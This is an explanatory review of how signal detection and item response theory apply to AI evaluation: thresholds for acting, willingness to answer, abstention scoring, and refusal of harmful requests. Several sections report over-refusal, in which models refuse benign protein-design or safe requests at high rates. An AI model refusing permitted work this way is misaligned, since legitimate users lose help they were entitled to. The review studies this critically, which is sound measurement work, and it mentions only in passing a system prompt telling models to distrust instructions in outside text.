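*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduces FlipAct, a test with a fixed zero that concerns the decision to act instead of the decision to answer. The paper motivates the test with two models that scored almost the same, 65% and 64%, on a benchmark about when to call a software tool. Gemma 2 9B rarely called the tool even when it should have, while Phi-3.5-mini called it on most examples, including many where it shouldn't have.

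Each of FlipAct's 1,880 questions describes a physical situation and asks whether using a certain tool would be wise. A rule scores the evidence for acting by taking the distance from normal before the tool is used and subtracting the distance after. For example, a very dry room is two steps from normal. A humidifier that adds two steps of moisture brings it to normal, for a score of +2. A dangerously wet room is three steps from normal in the other direction, and the same humidifier would leave it five steps away, for a score of −2. "Yes" is correct whenever the score is above zero. Language models classified the tools, but the rule determined every correct answer.

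For each model, Dong and colleagues fitted the curve

P(Yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(score − τ))).

The slope, *a*, measures discrimination. The threshold, τ, is the score at which the curve crosses 50%, so a model with a positive τ answers "Yes" less often than the rule warrants.

They tested 44 open models with up to 70 billion parameters. Discrimination generally rose with size within a family, for example from 0.34 for Qwen3 4B to 0.58 for Qwen3 32B. Across all models, the threshold τ showed no relation to size. Two releases of Mistral Small, both with 24 billion parameters, had thresholds of +2.18 and −1.10. Within some families τ did move toward zero as models grew, partly because it behaves almost exactly like c divided by d′, so better discrimination shrinks it even if c stays the same.

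In a subset of 18 models, *a* correlated at 0.67 to 0.70 with d′ on three of four other benchmarks about when to act, and hardly at all on the fourth. The thresholds had almost no correlation with c on three of the four. Discrimination seems to carry over between tests better than the threshold does, although the 18 thresholds covered a narrow range, which makes a correlation hard to detect.

τ is imprecise even though its zero is fixed. Models responded to whether a tool would help but not to how much, so their rates of saying "Yes" formed a step rather than a smooth curve. τ is the score at which the fitted curve crosses 50%, but in 9 of the 21 models with the best-determined thresholds, the observed rate never reached 50%. Dong and colleagues therefore use only the sign of τ and its rank among models.

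### A preference for the word "No"

Of those 21 models, 18 had a positive threshold. They could have been reluctant to act, or they could simply have preferred to say "No". Dong and colleagues separated the two by asking the questions again in reversed form, such as "Is using the tool a mistake?", so that "No" now meant acting. Reluctance to act raises the threshold under both wordings, while a preference for "No" raises it under the original wording and lowers it under the reversed one. If τ_d is the true threshold and *b* is the preference for "No", then

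original threshold = τ_d + *b*

reversed threshold = τ_d − *b*.

The true threshold is the average of the two measurements, and the preference is half the difference. Here are four of the 16 models tested this way. (Thresholds beyond ±3 are outside the range of the evidence scores and show only a direction.)

| Model | Original wording | Reversed wording | True threshold | Preference for "No" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
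| Phi-4 | 1.45 | 2.93 | 2.19 | −0.74 |
| Qwen3 14B | 2.62 | 1.46 | 2.04 | 0.58 |
| GLM-4 32B | 2.56 | −4.28 | −0.86 | 3.42 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 3.07 | −3.41 | −0.17 | 3.24 |

Phi-4 and Qwen3 14B were reluctant to act under either wording. GLM-4 and Qwen3.5 27B mostly said "No" whatever the question, and their true thresholds were near or below zero. Two smaller Qwen3.5 models behaved the same way, while the other twelve models stayed cautious after the correction. Any test that records readiness as a yes-or-no reply needs this control, including one that asks a model whether it knows an answer.

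### Moving the threshold on purpose

Dong and colleagues also tried to change the threshold without changing discrimination. They compared a model's internal activity on questions it answered "Yes" and "No", then added the difference to its activity on other questions. This made it say "Yes" more often. They next trained the original model to reproduce those answers without the added activity. On questions held back from the training, the results were:

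| Model | *a* before | *a* after | τ before | τ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.47 | 0.55 | 2.33 | −2.11 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.75 | 0.73 | 1.88 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.36 | 0.35 | 2.17 | 0.30 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.59 | 0.42 | 3.47 | 0.19 |

None of the changes in discrimination was statistically significant. For Qwen3.5 and Gemma, the data rule out a change of more than 0.12 in either direction, but the test was inconclusive for the other two models. By contrast, training on the correct answers raised *a* by about 0.5 to 1.2 and moved the threshold close to zero.

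On six other benchmarks, c moved toward acting for every model and benchmark pair that the researchers could score. This helped models that had been too cautious, such as Gemma, which gained six percentage points on a benchmark where its c had been 0.91. But it hurt some that had already been too ready to act. Mistral lost about ten points on a benchmark where its c had been −1.44.

A d′ calculated from a single point can be very misleading. One of these benchmarks, QuestBench, tests whether a model can tell if a problem contains enough information to solve. Qwen3's d′ on it rose by 0.72, while the area under its ROC curve fell by 0.01. The model had become no better at telling the two kinds of problem apart. Its d′ rose because its threshold had moved a long way along a curve with a slope of 1.42.

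When the wording was reversed so that "No" meant acting, most of the shift that training had produced on FlipAct itself changed direction, so the training had mainly taught the models to prefer "Yes". This preference can't explain the whole effect, because on the two of the six benchmarks without a "Yes" option, the trained versions of Qwen3 and Gemma moved further toward acting than versions trained only to favour the word. Qwen3's word-trained version still produced half to three quarters of the shift, so for some models a habit of saying "Yes" and a readiness to act may be hard to separate.

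## Treating willingness to answer as a second trait

Signal detection theory relies on a forced pass. School and university examiners rarely have one because they can't easily call students back to answer the questions they skipped. Instead, they have tried to estimate ability from a single sitting by comparing many test-takers on the same questions. Evaluators of language models may need the same approach when they have only the results of an ordinary run, or when a model keeps declining to answer in the forced pass.

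### Three ways to treat a skipped question

An examiner can count a skipped question as wrong, ignore it as if the student had never seen it, or model the skipping itself. Suppose two students take a test of 100 equally hard questions, and the weaker student skips more of them:

| | Right | Wrong | Skipped | Skipped questions the student would have got right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger student | 76 | 14 | 10 | 4 |
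| Weaker student | 40 | 20 | 40 | 10 |

Item response theory puts ability on a scale of log-odds. If every question has a difficulty of zero and a slope of one, a student's ability is the natural logarithm of the odds of a right answer. The first two treatments then give these estimates:

| | Stronger student | Weaker student | Gap in ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| If both had answered everything | 80%, or 1.39 | 50%, or 0 | 1.39 |
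| Skips counted as wrong | 76%, or 1.15 | 40%, or −0.41 | 1.56 |
| Skips ignored | 84%, or 1.69 | 67%, or 0.69 | 1.00 |

Counting skips as wrong makes both students look weaker than they are, especially the one who skips more. Lord objected to this because someone who skips a question would have had some chance of getting it right. Ignoring skips makes both students look stronger than they are, again especially the one who skips more. An item response model that ignores skips can adjust for the difficulty of the questions a student answered, but not for the student having picked the questions they happened to know.

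The two treatments can give a language model very different scores. On FinCutBench, GPT-6 Astra scores 3.5% if its abstentions count as wrong and 98.4% if the evaluator ignores them. When forced to answer, it scored 53.8%.

### One equation for being right and one for answering

The third treatment gives each test-taker two traits, ability (θ) and willingness to answer (ω). Bacci and Bartolucci (2018), in *A multidimensional latent class IRT model for non-ignorable missing responses*, trace the idea to a 1983 paper in which Lord called the second trait "temperament". Each trait has its own equation:

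P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

P(answers) = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(ω − δ))).

The first equation is the usual item response curve, with difficulty *b* and slope *a* but no guessing parameter. In the second equation, δ is how skippable the question is, and γ sets how strongly the decision to answer depends on willingness. For example, if γ is 1 and δ is −1, a test-taker with a willingness of 1 answers the question 88% of the time, and one with a willingness of −1 answers it 50% of the time.

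The last part of the model is the correlation between the two traits across test-takers, which is positive if weaker test-takers skip more. Researchers fit both equations together so that a test-taker's skips can inform the estimate of ability, as Glas, Pimentel and Lamers explain in *Nonignorable data in IRT models*.

Suppose both traits have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of 0.6, and a test-taker's skips indicate a willingness of −1. The best guess of ability before seeing the answers is 0.6 × (−1) = −0.6, with a variance of 1 − 0.6² = 0.64. If the few answers this person gave suggest an ability of 0.5, also with a variance of 0.64, the two estimates get equal weight and the combined estimate is their average, −0.05. Somebody who ignored the skips would start from a best guess of 0 with a variance of 1 and end up at 0.30.

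This correction shrinks as the number of answers grows. If the answers reduced the variance of the ability estimate to 0.01, the two estimates would be 0.48 and 0.50. Language model benchmarks often have thousands of questions, so the correlation will usually make little difference to the estimate for a model that answers many of them.

Bacci and Bartolucci use a version in which ability affects the decision to answer directly:

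log-odds of answering = γ₁θ + γ₂ω − δ.

This version assumes that the two traits are unrelated among people with the same background characteristics, so any further link between ability and answering must come from γ₁. If γ₁ is the same multiple of γ₂ on every question, it is equivalent to a version with correlated traits and no direct effect. Data can distinguish the two versions only if that multiple differs between questions, so that ability matters more for answering some questions than others.

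### When the two traits can be told apart

Willingness has to vary among test-takers of similar ability, or it adds no information beyond ability. Estimating both traits also requires each test-taker to answer some questions and skip others, because the data give only a lower limit on willingness for a model that answers everything and no direct evidence of ability for one that skips everything.

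The most demanding condition of the two-trait model is that, once ability, willingness and the question's parameters are known, whether a test-taker answers is unrelated to whether the answer would be right. Model B's twin meets this condition because it skips at random. It gets 250 of its 500 attempted questions right, so if all the questions are equally hard, its knowledge is correctly estimated at 50%. B, which does not meet the condition, gets 400 of its 500 right, so the same calculation puts its knowledge at 80%, although the true figure is also 50%.

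This error arises because B is selective about which questions it skips. The two-trait model can account for part of the error if B skips questions that are hard for every model, because the difficulty parameters reflect how hard each question is. But B may also skip a question because it lacks a particular fact that other models of equal ability have, and neither equation has a term for such gaps.

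*Performance of Missing Data Approaches Under Nonignorable Missing Data Conditions* distinguishes skipping that depends on the unseen answer, on willingness to answer, or on both. According to the paper, users may overestimate how well the available methods handle all three kinds. The two-trait model is designed for the second kind, but a language model that can tell when it doesn't know an answer would show the first or third.

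### Evidence from people

In *Modelling non-ignorable missing data mechanisms with item response theory models*, Holman and Glas (2005) developed a procedure for judging whether missing answers can safely be ignored and for correcting the estimates if they can't. They tested in simulations how much bias it removed, then applied it to a scale of medical disability. The weakest test-takers aren't always the ones who skip most. On the disability scale, more able patients tended to raise their ratings by leaving items out, while less able patients had less interest in impressing the nurses.

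Glas and Pimentel (2006), in *Modeling nonignorable missing data processes in item calibration*, simulated the stage at which testers estimate the parameters of new questions. Ignoring nonrandom skips significantly increased the estimation errors, and adding an equation for skipping largely solved the problem. However, such simulations favour the method if the simulated test-takers skip as the equation assumes.

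Rose, von Davier and Xu (2010), in *Modeling Nonignorable Missing Data With Item Response Theory (IRT)*, used simulations and real results from about 250,000 students in 30 countries who took an international assessment. They compared both simple treatments with two models, one with a willingness trait and one that grouped the students in each country by how much they had skipped. According to Bacci and Bartolucci, Rose and colleagues warned that the simple treatments bias estimates and make comparisons between people unfair.

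Bacci and Bartolucci's data came from 1,217 students who took an entry test for an Italian economics faculty in 2011. The test had 36 questions with five options each, and a wrong answer scored lower than a blank. Students skipped 9% of the verbal questions, 15% of the logic questions and 39% of the mathematics questions. Bacci and Bartolucci sorted students into three classes by ability and, separately, into three classes by willingness to answer, instead of assuming that the traits follow a bell curve.

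Willingness to answer was distributed differently from ability. The three ability classes were roughly symmetric, with 27%, 45% and 28% of the students. On the willingness scale, 87% of students were in the low and moderate classes, and the other 13% were far above them. A model without the second trait fitted the data much worse, even with a penalty on the larger model for its extra parameters.

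Gender, type of school and final school mark all predicted ability, but none of them clearly predicted willingness to answer. In the Madrid mathematics contest, girls left more questions blank than boys, so the result for gender may not hold for other tests.

Willingness had a statistically significant effect on whether students answered for 32 of the 36 questions. Ability had a significant effect for only 14, 10 of them in mathematics. Bacci and Bartolucci conclude that a blank on one of these 14 questions is a sign of low ability and that examiners can reasonably penalize it. A single rule for blanks may therefore not suit a whole test. However, students rarely skipped the verbal questions, so an effect of ability would have been harder to detect there.

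Ignoring the skips also reduced the share of students Bacci and Bartolucci placed in the top ability class from 28% to 19%, or about 110 fewer students. They had chosen three classes to match the university's decisions to admit a student, admit them with reservations or reject them, so the treatment of skips could affect who gets in.

### Refusal and bias in political statements

Few studies have modelled declining to answer as a separate stage for language models. In *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025) wrote 105 political statements and asked six models for their views on each. The models were GPT-3.5, the small Llama 3.2 1B, and four copies of these that the researchers had trained to be liberal or conservative. Another language model coded each reply on a four-step scale of agreement or as "prefer not to answer".

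| | Original model | Trained to be liberal | Trained to be conservative |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5: declined | 92.6% | 0.4% | 1.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B: declined | 55.0% | 3.5% | 12.6% |

The first stage of the analysis models the chance of declining to answer, with one logistic curve for each statement. The second stage models the direction and strength of agreement in the remaining replies. Wachter and colleagues describe the trait θ in both stages as a score for ideological bias, but they also write that the second stage fits a separate θ.

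If a single trait governed both stages, willingness and bias would be perfectly correlated. No model could be strongly biased yet rarely discuss politics, or balanced yet readily discuss it. A single trait also doesn't fit the results. On a scale from left to right, the original models were in the middle and declined most often, while the trained models on both sides rarely declined. A logistic curve can only rise or fall along the scale, so it can't fit a refusal rate that peaks in the middle.

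Fitting a separate θ in each stage avoids this conflict, but then the first stage's score measures how readily a model declines, and there is no reason to call it bias. The second stage also ignores the declined statements, so GPT-3.5's position depends only on the 7% of replies in which it took a side. Wachter and colleagues conclude that ordinary models are less biased than earlier studies suggested, partly because they often decline, but a model that usually declines can still lean strongly one way when it answers.

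Data from the six models could not have settled the matter anyway. To estimate how bias and willingness to answer are related, a two-trait analysis would need some biased models that often decline to answer, but every model with a trained bias had also learned to answer.

### Propensities with an ideal band

In the two-trait model, more willingness always means more answers. It doesn't represent the idea that a model can be too willing or not willing enough for a particular question. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues model this directly by giving each question an *ideal band*, the range of a propensity within which a model is likely to succeed. Their formula multiplies a rising logistic curve by a falling one:

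P(success) = *A* × σ(*a*′(θ − *l*)) × σ(*a*′(*u* − θ)).

Here θ is the model's propensity, *l* and *u* are the lower and upper limits of the band, and σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)). The adjusted slope is *a*′ = *a* + e^(1/*r*) − 1, where *a* is the basic slope and *r* is half the width of the band. This makes the curve steeper for narrow bands. Setting *A* = 1/σ(*a*′*r*)² raises the peak to exactly 1, and the chance of success is then close to one half at either limit.

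In one question, a journalist asks an economics analyst how an experimental biomedical technology will affect financial markets. The best option is to admit a lack of expertise and recommend other experts. On a scale where positive numbers mean a tendency to answer beyond one's knowledge, the band for this question runs from −3 to 2. With a basic slope of 1, a model at 0 has a 99% chance of choosing the best option, a model at 2 has a 52% chance and a model at 3 has a 19% chance. A model at −4 would also have a 19% chance, because it would be too cautious.

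A band needs two limits because its midpoint doesn't show how wide it is. The midpoint can be zero both for a question on which models of any propensity succeed and for one on which only a perfectly neutral model succeeds. If one limit moves to infinity, the formula becomes the ordinary item response curve for ability, in which more ability never lowers the chance of success.

Unlike most item response models, this one doesn't need a large population of test-takers. GPT-4.1 assigned each question its band by following a written rubric, so the researchers could estimate a single AI model's propensity from its own successes and failures. The estimate depends on the accuracy of those bands. The questions also have to be easy, because a model could fail a hard question out of ignorance rather than because of its propensity.

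Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested ten open models from six families (Llama, Gemma, Ministral, Qwen, Nemotron and distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1), along with GPT-4o and o1. To see whether propensities help predict performance, they trained a classifier to predict which of 360 reading questions a model would get right. Half the questions had no answer in the accompanying passage. They first gave the classifier 18 ratings of the abilities each question requires, then added the band for answering beyond one's knowledge.

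| System prompt | AUROC with ability ratings only | AUROC with the band added |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.686 | 0.703 |
| Neutral | 0.673 | 0.689 |
| Overreaching | 0.670 | 0.689 |

The AUROC here measures how well the classifier separates successes from failures. The gain is small and appeared in 18 of the 27 listed combinations of model and prompt.

They repeated the test on six existing benchmarks not designed around a propensity, adding bands for risk aversion and extraversion too. The AUROC rose by 0.019 on benchmarks the classifier had not seen in training. On familiar benchmarks it rose by 0.0015, which was not statistically significant. Because they added three propensities at once, readiness to answer may account for only part of the gain.

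The classifier's inputs described the questions but did not include each model's measured propensity score. The gains are therefore good evidence that the bands contain useful information about the questions, but only indirect evidence that a model's score predicts how the model will behave elsewhere.

### Few models, many relatives and a movable trait

Without bands from a rubric, an evaluator has to estimate every question's parameters from the test-takers' replies. The two-trait model has four parameters per question, or more than 17,000 for the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA. If each AI model takes the test once, the evaluator has to estimate a question's four parameters from one reply per AI model. The method recovered the parameters well in Bacci and Bartolucci's simulations, but their smallest sample had 1,000 test-takers.

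*Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) notes that AI evaluations may have only tens or hundreds of distinct models. Asking the same model again can reduce the noise in its results, but it doesn't add an independent test-taker. Wachter and colleagues ran each of their six models 105 times and treated the results as a sample of 630, which makes their estimates look more precise than they are.

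Takayama and Shimizu partly make up for the shortage by using right-or-wrong results together with, where available, the probability a model gives to the right option. In their simulations, adding models with these probabilities improved the estimates for the questions more efficiently than adding models with only right-or-wrong results. But the probability of a right answer contains no direct information about willingness, so the method helps mainly with the first equation.

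Many language models also share training data or a parent model. Takayama and Shimizu acknowledge that such relationships can violate the assumption of independent test-takers behind the usual standard errors. This is a particular problem for the correlation between ability and willingness, which may reflect a few companies' training choices. Four of the five models in the FinCutBench results come from OpenAI, and GPT-6 Astra, which had the highest forced score, also skipped the most. If an evaluator estimated the correlation from a group in which weaker models skip more, the two-trait model would count Astra's abstentions as evidence of low ability.

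A language model's willingness to answer can change with one instruction, whereas a person's can reasonably be treated as fairly stable during an exam. In the experiments by Romero-Alvarado and colleagues, the twelve models' default tendencies to answer beyond their knowledge ranged from −0.71 to 0.64. Changing only the prompt moved Gemma 3 from −1.72 to 1.67, a range more than twice as wide. An estimate of willingness, like a value of c, therefore applies only to the prompt used to measure it.

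Because a prompt can change a model's willingness to answer, an evaluator can also run a test that would be hard to run on people. The evaluator gives one model the same questions under several prompts, then fits a single ability across all the prompts and a separate willingness for each. If the fit improves a lot when ability can also vary by prompt, the two-trait model has failed the invariance check. The two-trait model would fail this check for model B. If all the questions are equally hard, the estimate of B's knowledge is 80% under the original prompt and 64% under the prompt that makes it answer more readily, because B gets a smaller share of its answers right when it attempts more questions.

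Requiring B to answer even some of the questions it skipped would reveal the error. On a random sample of 100 of those 500 questions, B would get about 20 right, which implies about 100 right answers across all 500. That puts B's knowledge at about 50%, with a margin of error of roughly four percentage points.

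## Measuring refusal of harmful requests

A refusal is a good decision if the request was harmful, whether or not the model could have answered it. People can label requests as safe or unsafe in advance, so an ordinary run on a mixture of both gives the evaluator all the data that signal detection theory requires. Judging an abstention usually takes a forced pass as well, because the evaluator has to find out whether the model would have answered wrongly.

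### Warranted and false refusals

In this analysis, an unsafe request is the signal and refusing is the response. A hit is the refusal of an unsafe request, and a false alarm is the refusal of a safe one, which researchers call over-refusal. The formulas for d′ and c stay the same. Discrimination (d′) now measures how well a model's refusals separate unsafe requests from safe ones, and the threshold (c) reflects how much evidence of harm it takes to make the model refuse.

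This reverses the meaning of c for a cautious model. Because the response is now refusing instead of answering a question, a low c means that the model refuses readily, whereas before it meant that the model answered readily.

Many safety tests contain only harmful requests and report how often the model refused them. Three invented models would get the same score on such a test:

| | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused | d′ | c |
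|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 90% | 5% | 2.93 | 0.18 |
| Model D | 90% | 50% | 1.28 | −0.64 |
| Model E | 90% | 90% | 0 | −1.28 |

Model E refuses nine in ten requests, whether or not they are harmful, so its refusals are no evidence that it can recognize harm. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a real model that, under one test condition, refused 99% of harmful requests and 99% of harmless ones. Similarly, if a new release refuses more harmful requests than the last one, it may discriminate better between harmful and harmless requests, or it may just have a lower threshold for refusing.

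### Over-refusal in biology

Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, asked 19 models for help with protein design. Each of 47 tasks came in three versions, which differed in the protein involved. The benign version used a human protein with no known security concern, and the dual-use version used a toxin or a protein from a tightly regulated pathogen. (A borderline version fell in between.) These are the results for four of the models:

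| Model | Dual-use requests refused | Benign requests refused | Difference (Youden's J) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 95% | 92% | 0.04 |
| Grok 4.20 | 82% | 3% | 0.79 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 33% | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 77% | 0.23 |

Kimi refused more dual-use requests than Grok, but it refused nearly as many benign ones. Its d′ is about 0.3, compared with 2.8 for Grok.

Weidener and colleagues measured discrimination with Youden's J, the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. By this measure, Claude Opus discriminated much less well in version 4.7 than in version 4.6. But J also depends on the threshold. A model with a d′ of 4 would refuse over 99.9% of the dual-use requests at either version's rate of benign refusals. The results are therefore consistent with a lower threshold and no loss of discrimination, though users with legitimate requests are worse off in either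 case.

The perfect hit rates also make it impossible to estimate d′ precisely. Allowing for sampling error, Opus 4.6's d′ could be anything above about 2.6, so Grok's higher J is not good evidence that Grok discriminates better.

Whether a model should refuse the dual-use requests is debatable, because they kept a legitimate research purpose. All four models in the table refused every time on 15 separate requests with an openly harmful aim. Claude's refusals of those 15 came back as content filtering, so its figures may reflect a filter around the model as much as the model itself.

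### Thirteen models under 72 system prompts

If readiness to refuse works like a threshold, new instructions should move c and leave d′ mostly unchanged. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, tested this on 13 models. They wrote eight kinds of system prompt, each with its own priority:

- answering directly
- refusing unsafe requests
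- clarifying ambiguous requests
- relying on sufficient evidence
- putting higher-ranking instructions first
- distrusting instructions in outside text
- giving safe partial help
- analysing a text without obeying it

Each kind of prompt had three levels of clarity. For example, a vague "refuse" prompt told the model to be safety-first, and an explicit one told it to refuse requests for harmful, illegal or abusive actions. The clearest version also explained what to do in uncertain cases. Each level had three wordings, for a total of 72 prompts.

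The requests came from two public benchmarks, HarmBench, with 400 harmful requests, and XSTest, with 200 unsafe requests and 250 safe ones that resemble them, just as a question about killing a computer process resembles one about killing a person. Ten open models received all 850 requests, while GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each received only 28 to 30, all from XSTest. A small language model read each reply without seeing the request and sorted it into one of six categories. Only outright refusals counted as refusals.

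Gupta and Tanwisuth then calculated how much of the variation in d′ and c each factor explained:

| Factor | Variation in d′ explained | Variation in c explained |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 91% | 94% |
| Kind of prompt | 8% | 29% |
| Clarity of prompt | 1% | 19% |

(Each percentage leaves out the variation that the other two factors explain, so the columns do not add up to 100%.)

The choice of model had the largest effect on both measures. The prompts clearly affected the threshold (c) but had little effect on discrimination (d′). The average c was 0.55 under "answer" prompts and 0.30 under "refuse" prompts, and all 13 models shifted in this direction. Clearer prompts also made the models refuse more readily, with c falling from 0.51 to 0.44 to 0.36 over the three levels of clarity. d′ did not differ significantly across these levels (2.36, 2.35 and 2.41).

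At a d′ of 2.36, the change from "answer" to "refuse" prompts has this effect:

| | c | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Answer" prompts | 0.55 | 73% | 4% |
| "Refuse" prompts | 0.30 | 81% | 7% |

The extra warranted refusals come with extra false ones. To refuse 81% of unsafe requests but only 4% of safe ones, a model would need a d′ of about 2.6. Choosing a model with better discrimination can reduce both kinds of error. Llama 3.3 70B had a d′ of 2.29, and Gemma 4 31B had a d′ of 3.02. If both had a c of 0.435, the average over the three levels of clarity, Llama would refuse 76% of unsafe requests and 6% of safe ones, while Gemma would refuse 86% of unsafe requests and 3% of safe ones.

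The kind of prompt had a small effect on d′, which was 2.46 under "answer" prompts, 2.28 under "clarify" prompts and 2.25 under "evidence" prompts. Most other differences were not significant, and their direction varied between models. Unequal variances may explain part of the prompt effect, because they can raise d′ under prompts that make a model refuse less.

Changes unrelated to safety can move the threshold too. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* that adding a blank image moved it in 17 of 22 model settings, toward refusing in ten and away from it in seven. Wherever refusals of harmful and harmless requests both clearly changed, they rose or fell together. The threshold was less cleanly separated from d′ in this study, since d′ fell in eight settings, rose in three and showed no clear change in 11.

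### Limits of the evidence on system prompts

The small samples make the frontier models' scores unreliable. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest d′, at 4.08, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 3.14 and Gemma 4 31B at 3.02. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.88. But Gupta and Tanwisuth compared all 13 models on the same 28 requests, only eight of which were unsafe, so one unsafe request changes a model's hit rate under any single prompt by 12.5 percentage points. The finding about prompts is more reliable, because it held both for the ten open models on all 850 requests and for all 13 models on the shared 28.

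The two lowest scores, 0.98 and 1.18, belong to models that DeepSeek trained to reason by imitating its R1 model. One of them is a version of Llama 3.3 70B, which scored 2.29 without that training. This training may have harmed discrimination, but the researchers also limited the open models' replies to 512 tokens (words or pieces of words). A reasoning model could reach that limit before it answered or refused, and an unfinished reply would probably not count as a refusal.

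The results also depend on whether only flat refusals count as refusals. Suppose a model receives 100 unsafe requests, flatly refuses 75, declines the harmful part of 15 while offering a safe alternative, and complies with 10. If it also flatly refuses 5% of safe requests, its d′ is 2.32 when only flat refusals count. Counting the 15 safe alternatives as refusals would raise d′ to 2.93. Under the flat-refusal count, a prompt that turned flat refusals into safe partial help would raise c, as if the model had become more willing to comply with harmful requests.

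The prompts did change these other behaviours. Under "clarify" prompts, 47% of replies asked for more information, compared with 32% under the other prompts. Safe partial help rose from 2.8% to 6.8% under prompts that asked for it. These percentages also include requests from a third benchmark, about conflicting instructions.

The judge was poor at recognizing safe partial help. A human rater found 27 examples of it among 105 replies from the frontier models, but the judge agreed on only five. The six it labelled as refusals affect d′, but the 15 it labelled as compliance don't, because neither compliance nor safe partial help counts as a refusal. The judge did better on outright refusals, matching 18 of the rater's 21.

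### Training a model to refuse more selectively

A developer who wants fewer errors of both kinds has to improve the model's discrimination between harmful and harmless requests, which probably requires training. In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) proposed a method for subjects such as virology, where dangerous and harmless questions share much of their vocabulary. They argue that a model trained only to refuse dangerous questions will also refuse many harmless ones that resemble them.

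The model first trains on biology texts in which a special marker precedes each sentence that an automatic scorer rates as hazardous. It then trains on hazardous questions, learning to predict the answer when the marker is present and to refuse when it is absent. The company running the model never adds the marker when serving users, so the model should refuse. The idea is that a model that has learned the answer can base its refusal on what it would have to reveal, not just on the topic.

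Lee and colleagues compared this with plain refusal training, which used the same data without the marked answers. The table shows how often two versions of Qwen2.5-14B refused hazardous biology questions and ordinary virology questions when they had to write their own answers. The values of d′ and c follow from those rates:

| Training | Hazardous questions refused | Ordinary virology questions refused | d′ | c |
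|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the marker | 87.9% | 30.1% | 1.69 | −0.32 |
| Plain refusal training | 94.7% | 48.2% | 1.66 | −0.79 |

The marker method produced far fewer false refusals but also fewer warranted ones, and d′ is almost the same. The two models therefore differ mostly in threshold. With the same d′ of 1.66 but the other model's threshold, the plainly trained model would refuse 88% of the hazardous questions and 31% of the ordinary ones. Each row comes from a single training run, and with only 166 virology questions, a real difference in d′ of 0.2 or 0.3 could go unnoticed.

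Similarly, on multiple-choice questions, the plainly trained model refused 97 of the 166 virology questions and the marker-trained model refused 33. But averaged over three runs, the marker-trained model also answered 18% of the hazardous questions correctly, compared with 2% for the plainly trained model.

A different comparison gives better evidence of improved discrimination. Lee and colleagues tried each method with a range of settings, such as different numbers of refusal examples. Within the range of hazardous accuracy that the marker method covered, it kept more accuracy on ordinary virology questions than any other method did at the same accuracy on hazardous ones. A shift in threshold can't explain this, because the comparison holds accuracy on the hazardous questions fixed. However, wrong answers lower accuracy just as refusals do, so the comparison doesn't purely measure how selectively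 the model refuses.

They also tested their explanation by varying the share of marked answers in the training data that were correct, from 30% to 100%. They measured "refusal selectivity", which is one minus the ratio of the refusal rate on ordinary questions to the rate on hazardous ones. Across 24 runs, models that retained more hazardous knowledge tended to have higher selectivity, with a rank correlation of 0.54. For the two models in the table, selectivity is 0.66 with the marker and 0.49 without.

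However, this measure fails the invariance check, because the plainly trained model's selectivity would rise from 0.49 to 0.65 if only its threshold changed. The correlation may therefore partly reflect differences in threshold, and calculating d′ for the 24 runs would help show whether it does.

### Models' predictions of their own refusals

A developer might also want to know whether a model can predict its own refusals, since it could then pass doubtful requests to a person. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) tested four models on 300 requests about ten sensitive topics, ranging from clearly safe to clearly harmful, along with two paraphrases of each request. Each model first predicted whether it would refuse and rated its confidence, then received the same request in a fresh conversation.

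In this analysis, the signal is an actual refusal and the response is a prediction of refusal. A low c means the model predicts refusal readily.

| Model | d′ | c | Predictions that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.51 | −0.42 | 93.0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.29 | −0.86 | 80.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.25 | 0.33 | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.40 | 0.18 | 88.9% |

All four models could predict their refusals fairly well. Llama had the second-highest d′ but the lowest accuracy, because it predicted too many refusals. On requests it almost always answered, 31% of its predictions were wrong.

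The predictions were worse for requests that a model refused only sometimes. GPT-5.2's d′ was 1.78 on requests it nearly always answered and 0.51 on those it refused 20% to 40% of the time. Some of this decline is unavoidable. If a model refuses a request in 30% of conversations, the best prediction is that it will answer, and that prediction will be wrong 30% of the time.

Confidence ratings were useful for some models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its highest rating to 85% of its predictions, and 98.3% of those were right. Llama's most confident predictions were right only 76.3% of the time, so its ratings would be a poor guide to which requests need a human reviewer.

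The results depend heavily on what counts as a refusal. Gondil counted partial refusals as refusals, in which a model declines one part of a request and helps with another. When only full refusals counted, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 88.9% to 56.8%, while Llama's hardly changed, at 79.7%.

This d′ also measures something different from the d′ of the refusals themselves. A model that refused every chemistry question could predict its own refusals perfectly, even though those refusals would not separate harmful chemistry questions from harmless ones.

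### Costs, request mix and test conditions

As with answering questions, the best threshold depends on the mix of cases and the cost of each error. If complying with one unsafe request is as bad as *K* false refusals, the formula becomes

best c = [ln(safe requests / unsafe requests) − ln *K*] / d′.

Suppose one request in 1,000 is unsafe and d′ is 2.36. If *K* is 1,000, the best c is about 0. If *K* is 100, the best c is about 1, and the model should refuse 58% of unsafe requests and 2% of safe ones. If *K* is 10,000, the best c is about −1, and the model should refuse 98% of unsafe requests and 42% of safe ones. People who agree about a model's d′ can therefore disagree about whether it refuses too much if they choose different values of *K*.
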